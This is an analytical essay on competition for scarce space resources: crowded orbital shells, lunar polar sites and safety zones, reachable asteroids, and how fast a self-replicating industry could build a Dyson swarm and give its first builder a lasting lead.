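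Independent estimates can be far lower. Hugh Lewis and Donald Kessler, two specialists in orbital debris, calculated in 2025 that most altitudes between about 520 and 1,000 km already held enough intact objects for collisions to create debris faster than drag removes it. Such a cascade would take decades or centuries to build up, and operators could slow it by removing dead satellites and rocket stages. Their threshold and SpaceX's volume measure different things, so low orbit may well have room for millions of satellites that all respond to commands while already holding too many that don't. Capacity therefore depends mostly on failure rates and disposal, and the FCC left disposal above 600 km unresolved.

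### Whether a licence amounts to possession

The FCC's approval gives SpaceX no exclusive legal right to any shell. When Blue Origin asked the FCC to state in the licence that it conveys no rights to specific orbital shells, SpaceX called the point a truism and objected only to being singled out. SpaceX's brief also quotes Article II of the Outer Space Treaty to argue that orbit lies outside US jurisdiction, and that US environmental law therefore doesn't apply there. If the US has no jurisdiction over an orbit, it can't grant exclusive rights to it. China could license a constellation at the same altitudes, and the FCC could only refuse it access to the American market.

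The ITU would not settle the matter either. It protects a system's radio frequencies from interference, but Starmind's main links are lasers, which fall outside the Radio Regulations, and Starmind's backup radio has no protected status. As more constellations rely on lasers, the ITU's queue will have less effect on who gets an orbit, and no other international body is responsible for deciding this.

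A full Starmind might physically leave no room for a newcomer to build a similar system at the same altitudes, but there would still be room elsewhere in low orbit. The four groups in Starmind's sample layout cover 686 to 744 km and 946 to 1,002 km, so a rival could choose other altitudes and find nearly as much sunlight. SpaceX calls its chosen range "largely unused orbital altitudes", as quoted in Scientific American, and that is fair for now.

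Starmind would leave very little room for other operators in the bands it filled. A newcomer would need SpaceX's tracking data and cooperation to fly between satellites 4 km apart, and SpaceX could withhold both without claiming to own the orbits. There are only ten 50 km bands between altitudes of 500 and 1,000 km. A handful of constellations this dense would use up the best sunlit orbits, and a country that arrived later would have to go higher, where radiation is worse and dead satellites stay up longer. The first operator in a dawn-dusk band would also choose which way round Earth its satellites travel, and anyone who joined it at the same altitude would have to go the same way or meet those satellites head-on.

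## Lunar sites and asteroids: which are scarce and how they can be held

The Moon's surface covers 38 million square kilometres, but missions keep choosing the same few places. *Concentrated Lunar Resources* (Elvis, Krolikowski and Milligan, 2021) reviewed the maps that orbiting spacecraft have made since the 1990s and concluded that each kind of resource typically has fewer than ten key sites, each a few kilometres across. *Concentrated Resources on the Moon* (Elvis, 2023) presented the argument to COPUOS, the UN committee on outer space, but made an exception for oxygen, which miners could extract from ordinary rock and dust anywhere.

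### Sunlit ridges and frozen craters

The Moon's axis tilts by only 1.5°, compared with 23.5° for Earth's, so near the poles the Sun circles close to the horizon all year. A high ridge there can stay in sunlight almost all the time, while the floors of some deep craters have had no sunlight for up to 3.5 billion years. Such ridges and craters can lie directly beside each other, according to *The Lunar Gravitational-wave Antenna* (2024). Over most of the Moon, night lasts about two weeks, and a base would need very heavy batteries or a reactor to get through it.

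The dark craters are cold enough to keep ice, which could supply drinking water, oxygen and rocket fuel. Elvis and colleagues cite estimates of up to a billion tonnes of water, about a 35th of what Lake Mead holds. This figure is highly uncertain, and instruments have found signs of surface ice in only 3.5% of these "cold traps".

The lit ridges are much scarcer than the cold traps. Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski (2016), in *The Peaks of Eternal Light*, put their total area at about one square kilometre. The name "peaks of eternal light" is a little generous, at least at the south pole, where maps show no permanently lit ground. The patches there that get sunlight more than 70% of the time each cover only a few hundred square metres. Height helps a great deal: ten metres up, one area of 200 by 500 metres has light more than 90% of the time. (The same paper also puts the peaks at a hundredth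 of a billionth of the lunar surface, which would be less than 400 square metres. One square kilometre is about 26 billionths.)

The area of the peaks is a poor guide to how much power they could supply, because the Sun is so low that anything tall shades whatever stands behind it. With the Sun 1.5° above the horizon, a 20-metre tower casts a shadow more than 700 metres long. Allowing for this shading, *Towers on the Peaks of Eternal Light* (2021) puts the limit for towers of up to 20 metres at about 55 megawatts on average. Towers two kilometres high would raise it to about 21 gigawatts. Ruppert, Ross and colleagues calculated in *Tall Towers on the Moon* (2021) that concrete towers of that height would be stable in lunar gravity. Each would take about 4,100 tonnes of concrete, which builders could make from lunar soil.

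Ruppert and colleagues also estimated that large-scale ice mining would need gigawatts of power, so the peaks can't support it without very tall towers. Such towers would also weaken the first arrival's position, because a latecomer could build a taller one on the sunward side and shade the older panels for part of each month.

The table lists other concentrated sites, with sizes from the 2021 survey by Elvis and colleagues. The last column lists what an industry could use instead.

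| Site | Number and size | Use | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron from asteroid impacts | About 20 areas, 30–300 km across | Metal that is easy to process | Iron in ordinary soil, at a higher energy cost |
| Richest thorium | 34 areas, each under 80 km | Reactor fuel | Fuel from Earth, or solar power |
| Richest helium-3 | About 8 areas, each under 50 km | Cooling equipment, perhaps fusion | Poorer soil across the lunar plains |
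| Pits | 221 known, few of them suitable | Shelter from radiation | Habitats under piled soil |
| Smooth far-side plains | 6 (Elvis counted 3 in 2023) | Radio astronomy | None on the Moon |
| Best sites for electromagnetic launchers and space elevators | One or two for each route | Exporting material | Other launch sites, with cargo that can steer |

### How a wire could occupy a ridge

In 2016 Elvis and colleagues described how someone could hold a peak without claiming it. Their example is a solar radio telescope made of a bare wire at least 100 metres long, on posts a few metres high. A small rover could unspool the wire. The telescope needs an uninterrupted view of the Sun, so it would go on a peak, and because the peaks are long and thin, the wire would run the length of one.

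The visiting rights in Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty would not help a rival, because visitors must not interfere with normal operations. Electrical equipment near the wire would spoil the data, and a rover could knock over the posts, so any visit would interfere. The owner would therefore keep everyone else from using the ridge, even to power an ice mine in the crater below, without claiming sovereignty or using force.

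One objection is that other states would recognise the pretext. In 2014 the International Court of Justice found that a Japanese whaling programme was not for scientific purposes and ordered Japan to stop it. But Japan had accepted that court's jurisdiction, whereas the Outer Space Treaty sets up no court. The scientific case for the ridge is also weaker than the example suggests. NASA's Wind spacecraft has recorded the Sun's long radio waves from open space since 1994, so a rival could reasonably say that the telescope should go there too.

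Equipment that has to be at the site would be harder to challenge, and solar panels need a sunlit ridge more than almost anything else. In 2021, Elvis and colleagues imagined an operator placing its panels in a ring around a resource and joining them with cables on poles. A wheeled rover could not get in without damaging the equipment, though one with legs might step over the cables.

Scientists and base planners are already interested in the same area of the Moon. *NASA Innovative Advanced Concepts Phase I Final Report* (2025) assumes that a proposed telescope array would stand near Connecting Ridge, close to some of NASA's original candidate sites for an Artemis base.

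### When a safety zone becomes control

The Artemis Accords deal with interference through safety zones, which are areas around an operation where the operator asks others to give notice and avoid interfering. A zone's size should be based on accepted science and engineering, and the zone should end when the operation does. Signatories also commit to free access to all areas of celestial bodies, so newcomers may still enter a zone after giving notice.

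Even a safety zone declared in good faith can be large compared with the site it protects. In 2021 Elvis and colleagues estimated that a lander's touchdown point is uncertain by a few hundred metres, and reported that NASA recommended staying two kilometres away from hardware already in place. A circle with a two-kilometre radius covers 12.6 square kilometres, more than ten times the estimated area of all the peaks. Landing rockets also throw up dust, some of it fast enough to leave the Moon, so no distance is completely safe. One lander could therefore rule out further landings along a whole ridge, although rovers could still drive in from outside and shared landing pads would reduce the dust.

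Since August 2025, the American debate has centred on reactors. On 31 July, Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, ordered work on a lunar reactor of at least 100 kilowatts, ready to launch by the end of 2029. *In Moon Race with China, Duffy Wants Fission Surface Power* (SpacePolicyOnline) reports that earlier American projects had aimed for 10 and 40 kilowatts. In the directive, which NASA Watch published, Duffy noted that China and Russia planned to place a reactor on the Moon by the mid-2030s, and wrote that the first country to do so "could potentially declare a keep-out zone" and obstruct an American base. Scientific American traced the legal argument to the Outer Space Treaty's duty of "due regard", which would oblige others not to interfere with a sensitive installation. In January 2026, NASA and the US Department of Energy signed a memorandum to develop the reactor by 2030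 (Space Daily, 2026).

The United States could use the argument just as well if it arrived first. A keep-out radius of about a kilometre is defensible, because NASA's design studies allowed a reactor to expose people at that distance to five rem a year, the legal limit for American radiation workers. But a reactor needs no sunlight, so its owner could put it behind a hill or on worthless ground and run a cable to the base. An operator that put one on the best-lit ridge would struggle to persuade anyone that the zone was only about safety.

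A notice area becomes control of territory when newcomers need permission to enter, when the zone is larger than the hazard requires, or when it stays in force after the work stops. Even a modest, temporary zone amounts to control if it covers the only good site and the operator could have worked elsewhere. China has not signed the Accords, so it has no duty under them to announce its own zones or respect American ones. The two countries owe each other due regard under the treaty, but no body can rule on what distance that requires.

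### The American and Chinese-Russian programmes

On current schedules, Americans will return to the Moon before Chinese astronauts reach it. Artemis III, planned for summer 2027, will stay in low Earth orbit, where its crew will practise docking with landers from Blue Origin and SpaceX (Kluger, 2026, *Why NASA's Artemis III Mission Will Be One of its Most Complex*). A crewed landing is due in 2028 (Beckinger, 2026, *How NASA’s Artemis III Lander Test Will Pave Way for Moon Landings*).

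China plans to land two astronauts on the moon before 2030, while a third stays in lunar orbit. The mission needs two launches of the new Long March-10 rocket, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030*. In late November 2026, China's crewed space agency still had to carry out a technical test flight of that rocket, People's Daily Online's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026) reported. The capsule and lander must also fly uncrewed before the landing. The robotic Chang'e-7 probe, which will search for polar ice, missed its launch window in August and will not fly until 2027, according to Kovac (2026), in *China delays ambitious Chang’e 7 mission to find water on the moon*.

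China and Russia plan to build a research station together near the Moon's south pole and to have it in basic form by about 2035, with a reactor to power it. Russia's share looks doubtful, since its first lunar lander in 47 years crashed in August 2023.

If these dates held, the United States would be ahead by a year or two in landing people and by about five years in nuclear power, which would let it choose sites first. But a few landers and one 100-kilowatt reactor could occupy only a few square kilometres, and both programmes have been delayed many times.

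### Asteroids within easy reach

Distance matters less for reaching an asteroid than delta-v, the total change in speed that a spacecraft's engines must provide. Getting from low Earth orbit to the Moon's surface takes about 6 km per second. In 2011, Elvis and other astronomers reported that a spacecraft could reach only 65 of the 6,699 near-Earth asteroids known in March 2010 with a delta-v below 4.5 km per second. Astronomers now know of more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids. At the same proportion, about 400 would be reachable, most of them tens of metres across.

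Nobody has a good estimate of this group's total mass. An asteroid 100 metres wide weighs roughly a million tonnes. Bennu and Ryugu, which take slightly more than 4.5 km per second to reach, weigh about 73 million and 450 million tonnes. If 1% of the 900 or so near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre were as accessible as the 65, those nine or so alone would weigh at least 10 billion tonnes. A figure of 100 billion tonnes for the whole group is probably generous, and it would be about a billionth of the Moon's mass.

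Very few of these asteroids would be profitable to mine. In 2014 Elvis estimated that about ten near-Earth asteroids held platinum-group metals worth mining, and that about 18 near-Earth asteroids wider than 100 metres held usable water. Elvis called the estimates highly imprecise. Allowing a delta-v of 5.7 km per second would raise the platinum figure tenfold, so better rockets would relieve this scarcity more than any rule for sharing the asteroids.

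No company has brought back asteroid material. Planetary Resources, an American firm, put two small test satellites into Earth orbit before a software company bought it in 2018. AstroForge, a Californian start-up, launched a miniature refinery into Earth orbit in 2023 but could not get it to work. In February 2025 it launched a probe called Odin to fly past an asteroid that might be metallic, but lost contact soon after.

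Governments have done better, but they have brought back only tiny amounts of asteroid material. Japan returned about 1,500 microscopic grains of Itokawa in 2010 and 5.4 grams of Ryugu in 2020, and the United States' OSIRIS-REx mission returned 120 grams of Bennu in 2023. The two countries have since exchanged parts of the Ryugu and Bennu samples, as owners would, and no state protested. China launched a probe in May 2025 to collect a sample from another near-Earth asteroid, so it has the same interest in keeping what it collects. Like the Moon rocks, these missions established that a government may keep a scientific sample, but they left open whether a company may sell thousands of tonnes.

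### What sells today and what a growing industry needs

Lunar or asteroid water is worth mining today only if it costs less than water launched from Earth, so every fall in launch prices reduces its value. Platinum-group metals can be worth shipping to Earth, but mines here produce only a few hundred tonnes of platinum and palladium a year, so a large delivery would lower the price that justified the trip. Helium-3 already has a few buyers. In 2025 the US Department of Energy ordered three litres of lunar helium-3 from the start-up Interlune. But even the richest lunar soil contains only about 25 parts per billion, so extracting a kilogram would require processing at least 40,000 tonnes of soil.

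An industry that builds more of itself mostly needs silicon, iron and aluminium for panels, wiring and structures. Ordinary lunar soil is about a fifth silicon and nearly another fifth iron and aluminium combined. Extracting them takes a lot of energy, but almost any site will do, so nobody could control the supply by holding a few square kilometres.

Carbon is the exception, because lunar soil contains only about 100 parts per million. Industry uses carbon in steel, plastics, lubricants and electrodes. Bennu's material is more than 4% carbon, which suggests that the whole asteroid holds about three million tonnes. Getting that much from the Moon would mean processing about 30 billion tonnes of ordinary lunar soil. The polar cold traps also hold some frozen carbon compounds, which makes them more valuable to a Moon-based industry.

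### Which sites would keep their value

The peaks would lose most of their value as industry grew. An industry that began with 100 kilowatts would pass the 55-megawatt limit for short towers after about nine doublings and the 21-gigawatt limit for two-kilometre towers after 18. The whole Moon intercepts about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight, some 600,000 times the higher limit. A ring of panels around the pole at 88° latitude would be about 380 km long and would always have some part facing the Sun, so an industry able to lay that much cable would not need the peaks. Holding them could still decide who starts first. A party that began two doublings ahead of its rival would have four times as much industry for as long as both grew at the same rate.

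The cold traps would probably matter for longer, because hydrogen and carbon are hard to find elsewhere on the Moon. They would also be harder to monopolise, since they cover thousands of square kilometres. Their importance would fall once ships could bring material from the asteroid belt. If a quarter of Ceres is water, as some estimates suggest, it holds about 200 million times as much as the billion tonnes the Moon may have.

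Near-Earth asteroids could supply a young industry but not a very large one. Collectors weighing one kilogram per square metre, with a total mass of 10¹⁴ kg, would intercept nearly as much sunlight as Earth does. That is about 7,000 times present human energy use, but only one three-billionth of the Sun's output.

Lasting leverage would come from controlling large bodies that have no good substitute: Ceres for water and carbon, Mercury for bulk material close to the Sun, and the Moon for its closeness to Earth and weak gravity. The Moon is only days away, and lifting a kilogram off it takes about a twentieth of the energy needed on Earth. Nobody could hold all of the Moon with the equipment planned for the 2030s. But if an industry surrounded each site with a two-kilometre zone and doubled its number of sites every year, its zones would cover the whole surface after about 22 years. A zone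 rule that seemed harmless for one reactor could therefore close the whole Moon to others as the number of sites grew.

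## How fast a Dyson swarm could be built

An industry that doubled every year would outgrow Earth in little more than a decade. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The planet has to get warmer to radiate more.

### Why industry would leave Earth

Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Human energy use would match that after about 12.6 doublings, but waste heat would become a problem much earlier. At 100 times present use, fewer than seven doublings away, it would add nearly 4 watts to each square metre of Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has about the same effect, and climate scientists expect that to warm the surface by about 3 °C.

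In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider nuclear fusion producing half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth, and estimate that it would warm the planet by tens of degrees. A simple calculation supports this estimate. That much fusion would add about 70% to the heat Earth has to shed. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature at which Earth radiates to space would rise by 14%, or 37 °C, from 255 K to about 292 K. Human energy use would reach this level after about 12 doublings.

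Balbi and Lingam (2024) modelled the same problem for any Earth-like planet and found that energy use growing by about 1% a year would make such a planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. Energy use would double about 14 times in that period. An economy that doubled every year would complete those doublings in 14 years.

Solar power on Earth largely avoids the heat limit, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but it is limited by surface area. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* allows for about 3,000 times present energy capture, or between 11 and 12 doublings, which would take about a third of all the sunlight reaching the planet, oceans included. Binder estimates that panels on all the world's land would produce six million gigawatts, only about eight doublings above present use.

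Power beamed down from space would warm Earth just as fusion would, so nearly all of a swarm's output would have to stay in space, along with the factories and computers that used it.

### The plan to take Mercury apart

The best-known construction schedule comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). The two Oxford researchers wanted to power the launch of probes to other galaxies, and they chose Mercury as the raw material because it is rich in metal and close to the Sun. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in 78 minutes.

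1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A third of the sunlight they catch becomes usable power. A tenth of that power drives electromagnetic launchers, which need about nine megajoules to throw a kilogram off the planet. The rest goes on breaking chemical bonds, refining and losses.
3. Factories take five years to turn the launched material into collectors and place them in orbit around the Sun. Half the material is suitable.
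4. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, where it runs more launchers.

The collectors would be mostly mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, comes to 3.92 kg per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg expected a much thinner film on a frame of struts.

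The loop is powerful because sunlight near Mercury is strong, at about 9.1 kilowatts per square metre. The first square kilometre of collectors would supply three gigawatts, and the tenth of that power set aside for launching would lift about a million tonnes of material a year. After five years, that would be enough for about 680 square kilometres of collectors.

The five years in the plan is the delay between launching material and getting power from it, though online discussions often treat it as the doubling time. Growing the swarm from one square kilometre to its final area of 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres would take about 55 doublings, or 276 years at five years each. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that the last of Mercury's material would be launched after 31 years and 85 days. Adding five years to process the final loads implies a doubling about every eight months. On the same assumptions,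 cutting the delay to one year would shorten the doubling time to a little over two months and the whole job to ten or eleven years.

The 31-year estimate excludes the time needed to invent the machines. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed only that AI and self-copying machinery would plausibly arrive "over the next few millennia". They also left out the material needed for the mines, launchers and factories, which is a large omission.

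### Doubling time and the last few years

The time that any self-expanding industry needs to reach a given size is

time = doubling time × log₂(final mass ÷ starting mass)

An industry that starts with a million tonnes (10⁹ kg) of equipment would have to double about 48 times to process Mercury's 3.3 × 10²³ kg, which is 3.3 × 10¹⁴ times its starting mass.

| Doubling time | Time for 48 doublings |
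|---|---|
| Ten days | 1.3 years |
| One month | 4 years |
| One year | 48 years |
| Five years | 241 years |
| 500 years | 24,000 years |

The last row is more realistic than it looks. In 1980 the engineer Robert Freitas designed a self-copying space probe using very cautious assumptions. It would have needed 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it gathered fuel slowly.

The starting mass matters much less than the doubling time. Starting with a seed of 1,000 tonnes of equipment instead of a million adds only ten doublings. At about $1,500 per kilogram, roughly the Falcon Heavy price, launching a million tonnes into low Earth orbit would cost $1.5 trillion, while launching 1,000 tonnes would cost $1.5 billion. Getting the equipment to Mercury or an asteroid would cost more, but a large company could pay for the smaller seed. Using it would delay the swarm's completion by ten years if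 the industry doubled every year, or by ten months if it doubled every month.

Half of all the material goes into the last doubling, because each doubling adds as much as the industry had already accumulated. Most of Mercury therefore disappears in the last four years of Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule. Those years contain six doublings of eight months each, which account for 98% of the mass. With a one-year doubling time, outsiders would still see more than 99% of the planet in place after 41 of the 48 years.

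### How much material a swarm needs

A swarm could be built without using up Mercury. The collector area needed to catch all the Sun's light is proportional to the square of the collectors' distance from it, so a swarm at a tenth of Earth's distance needs only 1% of the area it would need at Earth's distance, but its collectors get much hotter. The table gives the mass of a complete swarm at two weights per square metre, with that mass as a multiple of the asteroid belt's in brackets. The lighter weight is for a very thin solar panel Binder designed on paper for use on Earth. The temperatures are for flat, black collectors facing the Sun.

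| Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Mass at 1 kg/m² | Mass at 100 g/m² | Temperature of the first collectors | Temperature in a complete swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 × 10²³ kg (118) | 2.8 × 10²² kg (12) | 58 °C | 121 °C |
| 0.3 | 2.5 × 10²² kg (11) | 2.5 × 10²¹ kg (1.1) | 331 °C | 446 °C |
| 0.1 | 2.8 × 10²¹ kg (1.2) | 2.8 × 10²⁰ kg (0.12) | 774 °C | 972 °C |

A complete swarm runs hotter than a partial one because its collectors can lose heat only outward. The first collectors radiate from both faces, but once the swarm surrounds the Sun, heat leaving the inner face lands on other collectors.

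Some plans for a swarm rely on asteroids alone. The table shows that the main belt has enough material for a full swarm only if the collectors are both very light and well inside Mercury's orbit. Even at 0.3 times Earth's distance from the Sun, collectors of 100 g per square metre would need slightly more than the entire belt. An asteroid-built swarm could still catch a few per cent of the Sun's output, which is far more power than any rival on Earth could obtain.

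Close orbits also rule out ordinary solar panels. Silicon cells lose roughly 0.4% of their output for each degree of warming, so at 331 °C they would produce little or nothing. Aluminium parts would melt in orbits hot enough to bring them to 660 °C. Mirrors stay cooler because they reflect most of the light, which favours Armstrong and Sandberg's design. However, the heat engines at the focus need large radiators, which add mass. A builder would probably choose a distance between Mercury's and Earth's, and would then need material from Mercury, the Moon or another large body to complete the swarm.

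### Estimates of the doubling time

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a longer version of Binder's estimate of roughly a year per doubling, also accounts for poorer ores and gives a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years if owners reinvest everything. Binder notes that other estimates that assume full automation, including one by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar from 2025, are also close to a year. Economists who predict much slower growth are in effect predicting that AI will not automate everything. Binder accepts that they may be right, but considers that a question about technology, not economics.

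These figures assume an economy that burns fossil fuels, which Mercury doesn't have. When Binder switched the model to solar power with batteries, the doubling time rose to about a year and a half, because today's panels take so much energy to make. Energy would hardly be a constraint in space, because a collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about 45 times as much sunlight as a panel at a good site on Earth, averaged over day and night, and needs no battery. A case in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* fits these conditions better. It assumes that energy is free, so growth is limited by the time it takes to make machine tools, steel and other equipment, and the economy could double in about five and a half months. At that rate, 48 doublings would take 22 years.

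Better technology could shorten this further. Binder also designed a power system that uses as little material as possible, with plastic-film panels about as heavy as a sheet of paper, cheap iron batteries, and equipment meant to last one year instead of 25. With a 1,000 km power line, it would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. After adding the smelters and factories needed to make it, and up to 12 days of transport delay at each step, Binder found that such a system could double in ten days to a month.

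That limit applies only to energy production. An economy grows no faster than its slowest essential part, and Binder thinks the production of robots, vehicles and computer chips may grow more slowly because it depends on longer supply chains. So a one-month doubling time for a whole space industry is not known to be physically impossible, but there is no worked-out design for achieving it.

Forethought's essay goes further and suggests that growth could eventually peak at a doubling time of days or weeks, since living things copy themselves that fast. The comparison is weak because, as Binder points out, the fastest algae double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity, build rigid structures or send power over long distances.

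### Energy, refining and heat

Some critics doubt that the Mercury plan would ever recover the energy it uses. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* recounts a calculation by the Forbes writer Alex Knapp, with help from the astronomer Phil Plait, that it would take 174 years to recover the energy used to dismantle the planet. If that energy is the 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules needed to overcome Mercury's gravity, 174 years implies that the collectors catch less than a millionth of the Sun's output. A complete swarm at one-third efficiency would recover it in about four hours. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, each collector recovers its share of the energy used for launching and refining in less than three days, so energy does not limit the plan.

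The plan includes the energy for refining, contrary to another complaint about it. It allows about 80 megajoules for each kilogram launched, or 160 for each usable kilogram, which is generous by today's standards. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts current energy use at about 13 megajoules per kilogram for steel, 66 for electronics silicon and 76 for aluminium.

The plan leaves out the refinery. Binder's lightest practical aluminium smelter weighs about 200 tonnes and produces 810 tonnes a year. At that ratio, processing the first million tonnes a year would require about 250,000 tonnes of smelters, while the square kilometre of collectors powering them would weigh only about 4,000 tonnes. A smelter takes three months to produce its own weight in metal, not counting the mines, the launchers and the machines that build smelters. Eight months per doubling is believable for a mature industry,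 but the near-700-fold growth in the first five-year cycle is not, unless someone brings the factories from elsewhere.

Heat is a more serious difficulty. Launching nearly all of Mercury in four years would take an average of 1.4 × 10²² watts. If 1% of that turned into heat on the planet, and the ground had to radiate it away, the surface would reach about 2,400 K, well above the melting point of iron. The launched material could carry this heat off, since it would warm by only about 100 K. Heat from refining and other losses is harder to deal with, because these take nine times as much energy as launching, enough to vaporise the planet if the heat stayed there. The refining would have to happen in space, in factories with very large radiators, and the launchers would have to waste almost no energy. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling Mercury's core, but their schedule allows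 no time for it.

Asteroids are easier to cool because they are small and have a lot of surface for their mass, and removing material from them takes very little energy. But most are far from the Sun. Sunlight in the middle of the main belt is about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury, and the lowest-energy path from there to an orbit at 0.3 times Earth's distance from the Sun takes about 11 months. Starting with near-Earth asteroids could avoid some of that delay, but those would run out early.

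### Rare materials, radiation and missing machines

The designs with the fastest growth on Earth use materials that are scarce in space. Binder's thin panel needs caesium, and building 100 terawatts of such panels, about five times present world energy use, would exhaust the known reserves. The panel is also mostly plastic, and a complete swarm at 0.3 times Earth's distance from the Sun would contain about 1.6 × 10²¹ kg of carbon. That is two thirds of the mass of the asteroid belt, and even a carbon-rich asteroid like Bennu is only about 4% carbon. The heat at that distance would also destroy the plastic. Builders would have to use silicon, iron, aluminium and glass instead, which are plentiful but take more energy to make into thin, durable sheets, though enough energy would be available near the Sun.

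Chips are the hardest input to supply. At first a space industry could import them from Earth. If one gram in every kilogram of equipment came from Earth, an industry of a billion tonnes would need a million tonnes of imports, or about 10,000 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. But that industry would be only ten doublings beyond the million-tonne seed. For the remaining 38 doublings, it would have to make its own chips, which requires some of the most complicated factories that exist.

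Radiation and dust would wear out collectors, and the particle storms that damage electronics are roughly ten times as intense at 0.3 times Earth's distance from the Sun as they are near Earth. This wear would slow growth but not stop it. If collectors and machines lasted five years on average, an industry that would otherwise double every year would double about every 1.4 years, and 48 doublings would take 67 years instead of 48.

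The strongest reason to expect a long wait is that some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock, even on Earth with engineers there to help. Chemical production beyond Earth has barely begun. NASA's MOXIE instrument made 122 grams of oxygen on Mars between 2021 and 2023. Most of the steps, such as smelting metal and making solar cells, are familiar on Earth, but machines would have to perform all of them in a vacuum with local materials, and repair one another. AI that can do any engineer's work would greatly speed up the design, but it would still have to test equipment in places that take months or years to reach.

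### When building could start

One forecast among people who study space governance has construction starting between 2035 and 2060 and taking 20 to 60 years, and so finishing between 2055 and 2120. It rests partly on an unpublished version of Armstrong and Sandberg's model that mines asteroids and allows for refining, so outsiders can't check it. Over 48 doublings, 20 to 60 years means a doubling every 5 to 15 months. Binder's models give a range close to this for today's methods, from the case with free energy to a fully reinvested economy with construction delays. The forecast is therefore reasonable for an industry that works as well in space as on Earth, but optimistic for the first generation of machines, which probably won't work that well.

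A start in 2035 looks early, because AI would have to be capable of nearly all human work by about 2030 and robots would have to multiply quickly after that. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years. Until suppliers expand, the supply of precision gears limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Owners of the first capable robots would also have plenty of profitable work for them on Earth, where energy use could double at least eight times. They might still send a 1,000-tonne seed of equipment into space early, because it would cost them little and starting a year late could matter a great deal at the end.

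A builder with only a small part of a swarm would have far more energy than everyone on Earth. The same forecast puts the output of 0.1% of a swarm at 700 million times Earth's energy, which seems to be about ten times too low. That fraction of the Sun's light is 3.8 × 10²³ watts. At one-third efficiency it would supply 1.3 × 10²³ watts, nearly seven billion times present human energy use. On a 48-doubling schedule, the builder would reach 0.1% ten doublings before the end, about four fifths of the way through.

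## Whether the first to start would take nearly everything

A party that held 0.1% of a swarm would have far more energy than everyone on Earth, but not far more than a rival with nearly as large a share. The gap between them would depend on how their industries grew and how much later the second started. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson described two ways a leader could widen its lead without attacking anyone. Its growth could speed up as its economy got bigger, or it could take resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space.

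### Growth that speeds up with size

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. While they all grow at the same steady rate, the ratios between them don't change, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times the size. AI that could do all human work might change this, because a country could then turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

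Davidson illustrates the idea with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger country always grows faster. Suppose two countries start with 60% and 40% of world output and neither trade nor copy each other. When the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger has 86% of the total. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%, and the smaller has not quite tripled. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe growth before physical limits set in.

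Trade raises the bar for the leader, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half. Davidson thinks AI could get the United States there, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (Eight times 25% is more than the whole, so the comparison works only for output relative to everyone else's. One to three would become eight to three, or 73%.)

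Leaving the trading system would be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the leader's output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The leader might also win better terms by threatening to leave, without actually doing so.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can skip the research and copy the result, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built on American training methods. Most of the world's workers and factories will also be outside whichever country leads in AI. If the United States led, its AI companies would compete to sell advice to German manufacturers, German workers would use it to build the first advanced robots, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. To stop this, the American government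 would have to block sales that its companies badly wanted to make. Davidson concludes that a leader with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. A bloc of allies could attempt this by extending today's export controls on chips.

The members of such a bloc might distrust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to begin. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold such a bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop its regions from breaking away.

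A model from the research organisation RAND also produces both outcomes. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) reports thousands of simulations of a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they own. In some runs, technology spread and the gap closed. In others, a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance. This sometimes happened without an intelligence explosion, because wide use of AI generated data for improving it or profits paid for more hardware. The simulations are better evidence that both outcomes are possible than of how likely either is, because nobody has measured the inputs that determine which one occurs.

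### Taking what nobody owns

The argument from unclaimed resources does not depend on growth accelerating. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system. Rivals who understood that they would be at the country's mercy would try to stop it. They might resist less if it could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

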